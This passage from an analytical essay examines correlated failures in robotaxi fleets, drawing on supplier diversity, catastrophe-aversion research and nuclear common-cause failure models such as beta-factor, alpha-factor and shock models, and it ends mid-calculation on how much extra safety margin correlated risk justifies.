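When two systems disagree, the car also needs a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 in which two different programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land with backup procedures. A robotaxi might respond by stopping. If a storm made the two systems disagree in hundreds of cars at once, the safeguard could prevent crashes but cause a mass stoppage like those in San Francisco and Wuhan.

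Retraining can remove some of the protection. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that detected attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 percent. But of the 170,603 test cases, it got 784 wrong that it had got right before retraining. A camera system that changed in this way might start missing objects that the lidar also misses, even though its average performance had improved.

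Engineers cannot easily prove how much protection they gain from using several suppliers or models. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. According to *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019), US aviation guidance discourages relying mainly on N-version programming for reliable software because its effect is so hard to quantify. Engineers who cannot assume independence can instead estimate a beta factor, the fraction of a unit's failures that come from shared causes.

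### Several suppliers across a city

Using several suppliers across a city only limits how many cars share a given mistake. Each car still follows one company's software, so a rival's better program cannot correct that car's mistakes.

Suppose a city has one supplier, and a bad update happens once every 20 years on average and injures 40 people. With four suppliers of equal size, each with the same chance of a bad update, the city would have one every five years on average, and each would injure 10 people. The average is two injuries a year either way. Four suppliers are an improvement only if one event with 40 injuries is worse than four events with 10 injuries each.

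In the invented fleet of 4,000 cars, again with a correlation of 0.01 between cars from the same supplier, the result depends on market shares and on the correlation between suppliers.

| Suppliers | Correlation between suppliers' cars | Average crashes per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 4 | 12.8 |
| Four with equal shares | 0 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Four, one with 70% of the cars | 0 | 4 | 9.3 |
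| Four with equal shares | 0.005 | 4 | 10.2 |

Four equal and independent suppliers would almost halve the standard deviation. If cars from different suppliers were half as correlated as cars from the same one, the standard deviation would fall by only a fifth. With that correlation between suppliers, it would still be 9.2 even if every car had its own supplier. Supplier diversity lowers the correlation but, unlike a stricter error standard, does not lower the crash probability.

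Rival makers may still have several causes of failure in common:

- **Chips.** A hardware flaw like the Pentium division bug would affect every company that bought the chip.
- **Maps.** A wrong entry in a shared map database could mislead several fleets on the same road.
- **Training data and coding tools.** Companies that buy the same data may miss the same rare vehicles, and AI coding tools may put the same error into separately developed programs.
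- **Phone networks.** An outage could cut off remote help for every company's cars.
- **Roads and traffic law.** All the cars meet the same dark signals and confusing cones, and an ambiguous rule is like an ambiguous specification.

Whether a rival's cars would have kept running during the mass stoppages depends on what they shared with the stopped fleet. In San Francisco, a rival with its own remote workers would not have had to wait in Waymo's queue, but the same blackout could have overloaded those workers too. In Wuhan, a rival's cars could have kept going if the fault lay in Baidu's servers, but they might also have stopped if it lay in the phone network.

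### The price of a second supplier

A city that insists on several suppliers may have to accept some that are less safe. Suppose the best supplier has a safety margin of k = 8, close to Waymo's figure for serious crashes in San Francisco, and a second has k = 2. If each provides half of the driving, the combined harm is 31 percent of the human rate, or k = 3.2. That is two and a half times the harm the best supplier would cause alone, and the city would bear it every year to make rare shocks smaller. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar effect in code, where their most reliable pair of models scored 0.97 and the best model scored 0.98 by itself.

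Each system also needs its own evidence. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that AI has made it much cheaper. AI has not made road testing cheaper in the same way. To be 95 percent confident that a system's death rate is below the national 1.35 per 100 million miles, a regulator would need about 222 million miles without a death. A fleet of 4,000 cars with the same software, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in just over a year. Four suppliers with 1,000 cars each would each need almost four and a half years, and a major update could weaken any supplier's evidence.

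The tradeoff is much better if the suppliers are about equally safe. Two suppliers with k = 8 would keep the combined margin at 8, and a bad update from either would reach only half the cars.

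## If average harm is equal, why should clustered harm count for more?

Clustered harm matters more than scattered harm when it overwhelms hospitals or blocks emergency routes, because more people then die. People disagree about whether it also matters more when the number of deaths is the same, which is a question about values.

In the earlier example, a city can have one robotaxi supplier, whose rare bad updates injure 40 people each, or four suppliers, whose bad updates are more frequent but injure 10 people each, so that the yearly average is the same. A regulator who is neutral about clustering has no reason to prefer either option, while one who prefers four suppliers shows what economists call catastrophe aversion. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines this as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average,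 and calls the opposite preference catastrophe acceptance. "Catastrophe" is a technical term here and can refer to as few as two deaths.

### The case for neutrality

A death is equally bad for the person who dies whether or not others die at the same moment. If that is all that matters, a regulator should minimise the expected number of deaths. Correlation between failures does not change that number, so it would not justify an extra safety margin.

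Official practice mostly gives clustered deaths no extra weight. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life, which Rheinberger and Treich put at about $8 million for the US Environmental Protection Agency. A 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths therefore costs $8 million, the same as one certain death.

Neutrality also has support outside utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing. Suppose one coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die, and another decides which of the two dies. Utilitarians rank the two tosses equally, and so do the standard prioritarian rules, which give extra weight to people who are worse off. Some rules distinguish between the tosses, but they make the value of saving one person depend on the fate of people the decision doesn't affect. One such rule, from the economist Marc Fleurbaey,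 favours the toss in which both people share a fate.

Clustering can even be an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a hidden defect. If they fly separately, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but flying together almost eliminates bereavement within the family. The US president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. In both examples, the preference depends on what the deaths would do to the survivors.

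A neutral regulator still has to take mass failures seriously. A shock that injures 40 people once every 20 years adds two injuries a year to the average, even though 19 years out of 20 pass without a shock. Leaving it out because it has not happened yet would underestimate the average, whatever the regulator thinks about clustering.

### A cost function for clustered harm

A simple way to express the disagreement is to give an event with S victims a cost of

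Cost = Sᵃ

If a = 1, an event counts in proportion to its number of victims, which is neutrality. If a is greater than 1, one event with 40 victims counts for more than 40 events with one victim each, and if a is less than 1, it counts for less. The table shows how much each victim of a larger event counts, on average, compared with the victim of a single-victim event. The value 0.84 is Rheinberger's 2010 estimate from people's choices about road accidents, and 1.2 and 2 are illustrations.

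| Victims (S) | a = 0.84 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 1 | 2.1 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 1 | 4.0 | 1,000 |

High exponents have consequences that a supporter of neutrality would find hard to accept. With a = 2, the 40th victim of an event counts 79 times as much as the first. An accident that kills 10 people counts as much as 100 separate deaths, so a regulator who followed the formula would let 99 people die separately to prevent that accident.

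Using the formula also requires deciding what counts as one event, a choice that makes no difference under neutrality. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 189 and 157 people. With a = 2, the formula gives a total of about 60,000 if the crashes count as two events, but about 120,000 if they count as a single event with 346 deaths. By the definition of a shock they are two events, even though the same design flaw was behind both.

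Several European countries already limit industrial risks with FN lines, which set how often accidents that kill at least a given number of people may happen. If the line has a slope of 1, accidents with 100 or more deaths may happen a tenth as often as accidents with 10 or more, and a slope of 2 reduces that to a hundredth. Rheinberger and Treich interpret a slope above 1 as catastrophe aversion, but object that such limits have little basis in theory.

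### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

Suppose a hospital can treat 10 seriously injured people at once. Patients it treats immediately have a 5 percent chance of dying, and those who have to wait have a 25 percent chance (all these figures are invented). Four separate accidents with 10 injured people each would cause two deaths on average. If all 40 people arrived on the same evening, 10 would get immediate treatment and 30 would wait, and an average of eight would die, four times as many for the same number of injuries.

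Roads can become overloaded in a similar way. In the earlier example of an ambulance with two possible routes, ten times as many stopped cars made it a hundred times as likely that both routes were blocked, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.

A supporter of neutrality can accept all of this. Eight deaths are worse than two, and a regulator who looks only at the 40 injuries misses six deaths. Counting those deaths corrects the error and requires no special aversion to clustering. But accepting this concedes a lot in practice, because crash statistics record the injuries from each crash, not how many patients would have survived on a quieter evening.

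How badly a failure overloads hospitals depends on where it injures people. A flaw that injured 40 people at one flooded junction might overload a hospital, but a bad update that injured 40 people in 40 different cities probably would not, even if it injured them all within an hour. Overload is therefore a stronger reason to worry about clusters in one place than about a large national total.

A single exponent doesn't describe overload well either, because the exponent is high only near the point where capacity runs out. In the hospital example, deaths are proportional to injuries up to 10 injuries, so the exponent is 1. Between 10 and 40 injuries, deaths rise 16-fold while injuries rise fourfold, so the exponent averages 2. Between 40 and 400, it falls to about 1.1 because nearly all the additional patients have to wait.

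### Losses too large for the company to pay

A company with $1 billion in assets can't pay $5 billion in compensation. Rheinberger and Treich point out that this leaves victims without full compensation and weakens the company's incentive to prevent the accident.

Suppose a $5 billion shock has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $50 million a year, but a company with $1 billion in assets can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. It would save money by not buying a measure that cost $20 million a year and removed the risk entirely. If the same average harm came from scattered crashes that cost $50 million every year, the company would have to pay for all of it, so it would buy the measure. Clustering can therefore increase average harm by making prevention less profitable.

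The usual reply is that governments can require insurance. An insurer that must pay the full $5 billion will charge for the full risk and may insist on precautions. This would restore much of the incentive without a stricter error standard.

Insurance against clustered losses is expensive, however, even if everyone involved is neutral about deaths. In Kousky and Cooke's example, a correlation of 0.1 raised the money the insurer needed beyond expected claims from about $0.26 million to about $8.1 million. If holding that money costs 5 percent a year (an invented rate), the yearly cost rises from about $13,000 to about $405,000, which is about 40 percent of expected claims. Selling more policies does little to reduce this cost. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same point about software agents that share a model: the damage from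 a bad update does not average out across the fleet.

That 40 percent is a financial cost, so it can't serve directly as a safety margin.

### What a mass failure reveals

A mass failure can also show that engineers misunderstood their system. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argue in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that accidents signal future trouble, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of an accident's importance.

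Such a signal can be strong. Suppose a regulator is 90 percent confident that a fleet has a 1 in 100 chance of a mass failure each year, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that engineers have misunderstood the system and the true figure is 1 in 5. The regulator's overall estimate is 2.9 percent a year. If a mass failure then happens in the first year, the probability that engineers have misunderstood the system rises from 10 to 69 percent, and the overall estimate rises to about 14 percent, nearly five times what it was.

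This is a good reason to investigate mass failures thoroughly, but a weak reason for an exponent above 1. A neutral regulator would also use the new estimate, since it measures average harm. The strength of the signal also depends more on how surprising the failure was than on how many people it hurt. The Cruise crash of October 2023 injured one person and exposed a flaw in 950 cars, whereas the icy pile-up in Fort Worth killed six people and revealed little new about the danger of icy roads. Slovic and colleagues therefore reject every formula based only on the number of deaths, including those with an exponent above 1.

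Clustering may even help people discover a flaw. Forty similar crashes in one evening would be hard to miss, but if they were spread over two years and different cities, they might look like ordinary accidents and the flaw might go unfixed.

Loss of trust is a more serious harm. If a mass failure led a government to ban a fleet that was safer than human drivers, more people would die. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover 200 million miles. Human drivers would cause about 2.7 deaths over that distance at the national rate, while a fleet with a safety margin of k = 8 for deaths would cause about 0.3. A year's ban would therefore lead to roughly two more deaths, which a neutral regulator would have to count too.

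### Keeney's conflict between equal risk and avoiding catastrophe

Even when two risks have the same expected toll of deaths, delays and bankruptcies, some people would put more weight on avoiding the one that could end in catastrophe. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a certainty of 200 deaths with a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected number is 200 in both cases, but Sunstein would give priority to the second risk, because losing about two thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. This is persuasive partly because such a loss would ruin the survivors' lives too. The example has little bearing on a robotaxi failure with 40 victims, because the country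 would function as before.

An aversion to catastrophe also conflicts with fairness, as Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose one person has a 3 in 4 chance of dying and another has a 1 in 4 chance, and the two risks are independent. A regulator can make the risks equal, so that each person has a 1 in 2 chance. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, work out the probabilities:

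| Individual risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths | Expected cost if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/16 | 10/16 | 3/16 | 1 | 1.375 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 | 1 | 1.5 |

The equal risks are fairer, but they make it more likely that both people die. The cost function with a = 2 therefore gives the unequal risks a lower expected cost. The expected cost would be lower still, at 1, if one person were certain to die and the other were completely safe, because exactly one person would then die.

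Keeney proved that anyone who prefers equal risks and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths must also prefer the more clustered distribution. A regulator can still care about both fairness and avoiding catastrophes, but has to weigh them separately and sometimes trade one off against the other.

Keeney's proof assumes independent risks, which is a poor assumption for cars that run the same software. Bernard and colleagues show that the conflict can disappear if making risks more equal also makes them less correlated. Suppose two people have independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so the probability that both die is 1/8. If a regulator gives each of them a risk of 3/8, the probability that both die can be anything from zero to 3/8, depending on the correlation. It falls below 1/8 only if the correlation is below about −0.07, so one person's death has to make the other's less likely.

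Shared software would normally push the correlation the other way. One of their examples is a better navigation system for cars. It makes accident risks more equal by compensating for differences in driving skill, but it may also contain a bug that makes the system crash in every car on the same date, which would make the risks more clustered.

Often nobody knows how the risks are correlated. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers three people who share a limited supply of protection. If two are certain to survive and the third is certain to die, there will be exactly one death. If each has a 1 in 3 chance of dying, the average is still one death, but the total depends on how the risks are related. Exactly one person might die every time, or all three might die a third of the time and nobody otherwise. The paper proves that, in Keeney's model, greater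 equality always makes the total more uncertain if the relationship between the risks is unknown. A regulator who wants robotaxis to be equally safe in every neighbourhood may therefore have to accept more uncertainty about how bad the worst day could be.

### Are people averse to catastrophes?

Experiments give more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies about human lives. Thirteen indicate catastrophe acceptance, three indicate aversion and three are mixed.

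Transport studies are the most relevant to robotaxis. When Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, the public preferred preventing frequent accidents with one death to preventing rare, large ones. Public administrators were divided, with about 40 percent on each side. Rheinberger's exponent of 0.84 for road accidents means that people gave more weight to the frequency of accidents than to the number of deaths in each.

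*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) reports the main contrary result. It asked 118 participants whether it was better for one unidentified person out of 100 to die for certain, or for all 100 to face independent 1 in 100 risks. Both options average one death, but the independent risks carry a 26 percent chance of two or more. The certain death was chosen by 100 participants. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the experiment, 42 out of 53 people chose the independent risks.

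The other two results that indicate aversion come from unusual settings. The respondents in one study were 22 senior French officials, whose responsibility for local safety may have affected their answers. In the other, Itaoka and colleagues asked about nuclear accidents, which people tend to dread and have little control over. Robotaxi passengers also have little control, so they might see the risk as more like that of nuclear power than that of ordinary driving, but none of these studies tested this.

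Some of the apparent acceptance of catastrophe is probably a preference for fairness. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders at risk from a disease and a limited supply of serum. If everyone received the same dose, each would have a 10 percent chance of dying. If half received a double dose and the others none, the risks would be 5 and 15 percent. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses spread the possible death tolls more widely, but the difference is so small (a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths rather than 2.96) that it is hard to believe anyone chose on that basis.

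Wording can also reverse which option most people choose. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One had a certain outcome, and the other had a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. When they described the certain outcome as 200 people saved, 72 percent chose it. When they described it as 400 deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. Druckman later mentioned both the deaths and the survivors, and 43 percent chose the certain outcome.

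These answers are a weak guide to policy. The choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and few participants had ever had to make such decisions. People may also become numb to large numbers, so that going from 100 deaths to 200 affects them less than going from none to 100. Such numbing would explain an exponent below 1 but hardly justify it. Dread can bias answers in the opposite direction.

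Participants in Rheinberger's study also explained their choices by saying that they wanted to hold planners accountable for repeated small accidents but regarded rare, large ones as random. This reasoning may not apply to software, because a company that sends a faulty update to every car has made an identifiable mistake, which people might judge more harshly than bad luck.

### Physical harm and preference in the same exponent

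The exponent a can combine a fact about harm with a preference about it. Suppose S is the number of people injured at first, and the number of deaths grows in proportion to S to the power h. Suppose also that people judge an event by its number of deaths to the power v. The cost is then proportional to S to the power hv, so

a = h × v

Researchers could estimate h from data on ambulance delays and hospital capacity, though overload makes h vary with the size of the event. Surveys can measure v, but people who agree on the survey results could still disagree about which value a regulator should use.

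The effects of h and v can cancel out. If a regulator uses h = 1.2 because hospitals are sometimes overloaded, and v = 0.84 as in Rheinberger's study, a is almost exactly 1. If a second regulator also uses h = 1.2 but gives every death equal weight (v = 1), a is 1.2. The two regulators agree that overload kills people and differ only in how they value the deaths.

The right exponent also depends on what S counts. If S is the final number of deaths, including those caused by delayed treatment, it already includes the physical effect, and h should be 1. A regulator who then raised a because mass failures overload hospitals would count the deaths from delayed treatment twice. This would make the error standard stricter than the harm warranted, because the exponent helps determine how much extra margin correlated risk can justify.

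## How do engineers model failures that share a cause?

Engineers divide each unit's failures into those it has alone and those it shares with other units. They estimate the shared part from past failures or a checklist. The standard models come from nuclear safety, where pumps, valves and generators have backups. Only part of the method applies to a fleet of cars, because the cars do not back each other up.

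### Why multiplying probabilities was not enough

Reactors have spare pumps so that cooling continues if one pump breaks. If each pump fails on one start in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two pumps both fail one time in a million, and three all fail one time in a billion. Under that assumption, designers could reach almost any level of safety by adding pumps.

Backup components failed together more often than chance would predict. The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) cites a database with 113 common-cause events among 2,654 events from 1972 to 1981, or about 1 in 23. If two pumps each failed independently on one start in 1,000, only about 1 in 2,000 failure events would involve both. Shared causes also stood out in reactor incidents because redundancy protected so well against other failures that chance coincidences were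 rare.

Some of the shared causes were hard to imagine in advance. Rubel's *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle* (1976) lists pieces of fish that clogged the cooling passages of emergency engines. In another case, three emergency generators could not take up their load because extreme cold had made their speed governors sluggish. Extreme cold can also cut off a plant's outside power, so the generators were most likely to fail when the plant needed them.

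Engineers can model some shared causes directly. If two pumps run on the same power supply, an analyst can include the supply in the calculation as a component that may fail. The special models described below cover the remaining shared causes, such as a mistake that a maintenance crew repeats on every pump. The NRC procedures warn analysts not to count the same events under both methods.

### The beta factor

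In 1975 the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a model that needs only two numbers. One is Q, the probability that a unit fails. The other is the beta factor, β, the share of those failures that comes from causes the unit shares with others. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit in the group. With two pumps, Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the calculation has four steps:

1. A shared cause disables both pumps with probability βQ = 0.0001.
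2. Each pump fails by itself with probability (1 − β)Q = 0.0009.
3. Both pumps fail separately at the same time with probability 0.0009², or 0.00000081.
4. Adding the two ways of losing both pumps gives 0.00010081, or about one in 9,900.

As a formula, leaving out a negligible overlap between the two terms:

Probability that both fail = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Only a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause, but both pumps are about 100 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. The table gives the result for other beta factors, with Q still at 0.001.

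| Beta factor | Both of two pumps fail | All of three pumps fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 167,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

With a beta factor (β) of 0.1, a third pump adds almost no protection. Making the pumps more reliable also helps less than it would if failures were independent. Halving Q only halves the probability of losing both pumps, instead of cutting it to a quarter. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.005 makes losing both pumps about 17 times less likely, even if neither pump becomes more reliable.

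For two units that seldom fail, β nearly equals the correlation coefficient, r, which is 0.0999 in the example. In a larger group, β and r can be very different because a shared cause may disable only some of the units.

### When only some of the units fail

Most common-cause events at nuclear plants do not disable the whole group. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for US plants that add up to 405 events from 1997 to 2020, of which 69, or 17 percent, were complete failures. The beta-factor model treats every shared failure as complete, so it tends to overestimate the probability that the whole group fails. An NRC study of estimation methods found that the model sometimes overestimated the true probability by several orders of magnitude.

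The multiple-Greek-letter model corrects this by adding a parameter for each further unit. For three pumps it uses β and γ, where γ is the probability that a cause shared by at least two pumps also disables the third. If β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, all three pumps fail from a shared cause with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, which is half the beta-factor result. A fourth pump requires another parameter, δ.

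Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed the alpha-factor model in 1987. It is easier to estimate because it counts events instead of failed units. In a group of m units, αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k units fail:

αₖ = events with k failures ÷ all failure events

Suppose engineers have records of 100 failure events in groups of three pumps. One pump failed in 95 events, two failed in 3 and all three failed in 2. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, so 5 percent of events had a shared cause. Those events accounted for 12 of the 107 pump failures, so the beta factor is about 0.11, and confusing it with the 5 percent would cause an error of about a factor of two.

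According to Ma and colleagues, the multiple-Greek-letter and alpha-factor models are still the main ones used in US nuclear risk assessments. They also describe a newer version of the alpha-factor model that gives each type of cause its own alpha factors. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, they estimate that 1.07 percent of all failure events involve two pumps, compared with 3.47 percent of those with environmental causes, 1.94 percent of those caused by human error and 1.52 percent of those caused by design errors. An average across all causes can therefore greatly understate how often failures from one type of cause involve two pumps.

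### Random shocks

William Vesely's binomial failure rate model starts with the event that causes the failures. Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, describes it as a system whose components can fail individually but also face random shocks. Each component has the same probability, ρ, of failing in a shock. If shocks arrive at a rate of μ a year and there are m components, then

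Yearly rate of shocks with k failures = μ × (number of ways to choose k from m) × ρᵏ(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a shock hits four pumps once every 10 years on average, and each shock gives each pump a 30 percent chance of failing. No pump fails in 24 percent of shocks, one fails in 41 percent, two in 26 percent and three in 8 percent. All four fail in 0.8 percent of shocks, or about once every 1,200 years.

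That may be too optimistic if some shocks are much more violent than others. A later version of the model adds lethal shocks, which always disable every component. If the pumps also faced a lethal shock once every 500 years, all four would fail about once every 360 years, usually because of a lethal shock. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, studied lethal shocks that arrive at a constant average rate. Such shocks could make the failure of a reactor's redundant protection channels orders of magnitude more likely than chance failures alone would.

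The shock model treats how often shocks arrive separately from how many units each one disables. A beta factor of 0.1 could come from frequent shocks that disable a few units or from rare ones that disable many.

### Where the numbers come from

A single plant has too few common-cause failures for reliable estimates, so engineers use data from the whole industry. The NRC procedures require an analyst to review each event and judge whether it could happen at the plant in question and how many units it would disable there. If an event occurred in a group of four pumps and the plant has a group of three, the analyst must estimate its likely effect on three. The NRC's later guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485, also cover the alpha-factor method.

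These judgements matter more than the choice of formula. In an international exercise that began in 1984, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency water system at Germany's Grohnde nuclear plant. Once analysts agreed on the system and interpreted the data consistently, the choice among established models made little difference. Most of the uncertainty came from collecting and interpreting the data. For example, if two pumps fail a week apart because of the same faulty part, one analyst may record a common-cause event and another two separate failures.

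The estimates also assume that a ratio measured in one set of systems applies to another, a limitation O'Connor and Mosleh acknowledge in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. Common-cause events at US plants have also become rarer, which leaves less data for measuring the remaining risk. Ma and colleagues report that these events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and they suggest that a new method may be necessary.

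Engineers without suitable failure data can estimate the beta factor by scoring a checklist. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has one with 37 questions covering eight kinds of defence against shared causes. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the standard's range for the beta factor as 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment, such as sensors and valves.

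That part of the standard deals with hardware-related common-cause failures, according to Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*, so the range for programmable electronics is not a beta factor for software. A computer can overheat or a circuit board can fail without any error in the program.

### Why identical software is different

Two pumps of the same model always differ slightly, for example in wear or in how well they are sealed, so one may survive a shock that disables the other. Copies of a program have no such differences, and redundant channels in a reactor often receive the same inputs, so whatever triggers a flaw in one channel will probably trigger it in the others.

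When both channels run the same software, the beta factor for software flaws is close to 1. Suppose each of two channels fails with probability 0.001, and software causes a fifth of those failures. If the beta factor is 0.05 for hardware and 1 for software, the probability of a shared failure is 0.00004 from hardware and 0.0002 from software. The overall beta factor is then 0.24, nearly five times the hardware figure, and software causes five sixths of the shared failures. Using separately written programs would lower the software's beta factor, but the Knight and Leveson experiment showed that engineers cannot assume it falls to zero.

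The calculation also requires a probability of software failure, which is hard to obtain. Pumps keep wearing out in similar ways, so their past failures help predict future ones. But programmers normally remove a software flaw once they find it, and the next version may contain a different one. Zhang, Bao and colleagues note in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that analysts of common-cause failure in control systems have concentrated on hardware, and that software remains an obstacle to approving digital systems. Modellers have adapted the beta factor by letting one software component belong to several groups, each with its own shared causes, but they still lack operating data.

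US nuclear regulators have mostly avoided the need to estimate how likely software is to cause a common-mode failure. Under NRC policy from 1993, an applicant must instead suppose that such a failure happens during each event in the plant's accident analysis, and work out the consequences with realistic assumptions. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of protection.

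The Commission has since relaxed this approach. According to the NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023), applicants may also use risk-informed methods, which consider how likely and serious a failure is, to show they have enough layers of protection. The NRC added the change to its reviewer guidance in May 2024. Reviewers still examine what would happen if the applicant failed to prevent a shared software failure.

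Digital systems also create a dependence that the beta factor was not meant to describe. If one controller operates several pumps, its failure can stop them all even when the pumps are sound. Ma and colleagues recommend modelling that connection explicitly, as analysts already do with a shared power supply. Waymo's vehicles in San Francisco similarly shared a remote-help service. An analyst could model that dependence directly from the number of workers and the rate of requests, without estimating a beta factor.

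### Cars do not back each other up

When one of two redundant pumps fails, the other keeps the reactor cool, so almost all the danger comes from losing both. In a robotaxi fleet, a single crash does harm even if every other car drives perfectly.

If two cars each crash with probability 0.001, and a tenth of each car's crashes come from a shared cause (a beta factor of 0.1), the expected number of crashes is the same as if the cars crashed independently. The probability that both crash is about a hundred times higher, but the probability that exactly one crashes is lower. A regulator who demanded a safety margin of k = 100 because double crashes are a hundred times likelier would be treating single crashes as harmless. Regulators therefore cannot simply use the beta factor as a multiplier for a fleet's error standard.

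Some robotaxi failures do involve redundancy. An ambulance with two possible routes can still get through if stalled cars block only one. The nuclear calculation applies fairly directly to such cases, with the routes rather than the cars as the redundant units.

A stockpile of nuclear weapons is a closer analogue to a fleet, because an accident with one weapon is dangerous whatever the others do. Darby (2011), an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, explains in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation on Reliability* that the accepted limits applied to the failure probability of an individual weapon and assumed that weapons fail independently. Darby extended those limits to cover common-cause failure as the stockpile aged. This is a precedent for revising a limit on individual units to allow for shared causes, but it does not give a value of k for cars.

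The beta-factor model also gives a strange picture of a large fleet, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit. Take the invented fleet of 4,000 cars again, with an average of 4 crashes a year and a correlation of 0.01. Shocks of very different sizes could produce that same correlation:

| Share of the fleet that crashes in a shock | Cars that crash | Average time between shocks | Beta factor |
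|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 40 years | 0.5 |
| 5% | 200 | 250 years | 0.2 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 100,000 years | 0.01 |

All three fleets have the same average and the same standard deviation, 12.8 crashes a year. Only the bottom row fits the beta-factor model. A regulator might reasonably ignore an event expected once in 100,000 years, but not one that injures people in 80 cars every 40 years. The choice of model made little difference at Grohnde, where the teams studied a small group of components, but in a fleet of thousands it can determine whether the risk looks remote or urgent.

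Waymo's construction-zone recall shows the same problem with real cars. The 13 known entries into construction zones happened on three days and involved one, five and seven cars. If the entries on each day had a shared cause, 12 of the 13 failures were shared, and the beta factor for that flaw was about 0.92. The beta-factor model, taken literally, would then imply that nearly every failure should have involved all 3,871 cars, but no more than seven were involved on any of those days.

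The shock model fits best because it allows a shock to affect any number of cars. It separates independent crashes, which a company can estimate from miles driven, from shocks, which need their own rate and size. The share of units affected has ranged from about 0.2 percent in the largest construction-zone cluster to 10 percent or more in Wuhan and in the ignition-interlock attack.

The simplest version of the model gives every car the same chance of failing in every shock, so it cannot produce that much variation. In a fleet of 1,000 with a 10 percent chance per car, about 95 percent of shocks would disable between 80 and 120 cars. Real shocks may reach one junction or a whole city, and cars near the trigger are much more likely to fail. Failures can also make further failures more likely, as they did in Waymo's queue for remote help. A fleet model therefore needs a rate for each shock size,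 S, instead of one average probability for every car.

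## How much extra margin does correlated risk justify?

Correlated risk justifies no extra margin if a regulator gives every victim equal weight, and usually only a small one if the regulator is mildly averse to large accidents. A large margin is justified only if the regulator is strongly averse to large accidents or expects very large correlated failures, and there is almost no data on how large those failures would be. The calculations below use mostly invented inputs, so they illustrate how the margin varies rather than estimate its value.

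### Deriving the margin

Let b be the share of machine harm that comes in shocks. Each shock has S victims, and every other accident has one. As before, an event with S victims costs S to the power a, and a = 1 gives every victim equal weight. With b = 0.05, S = 100 and a = 1.5, the calculation for 2,000 victims has four steps:

1. Separate accidents hurt 1,900 people at a cost of 1 each, or 1,900 in total.
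2. One shock hurts the other 100 people at a cost of 100 to the power 1.5, or 1,000.
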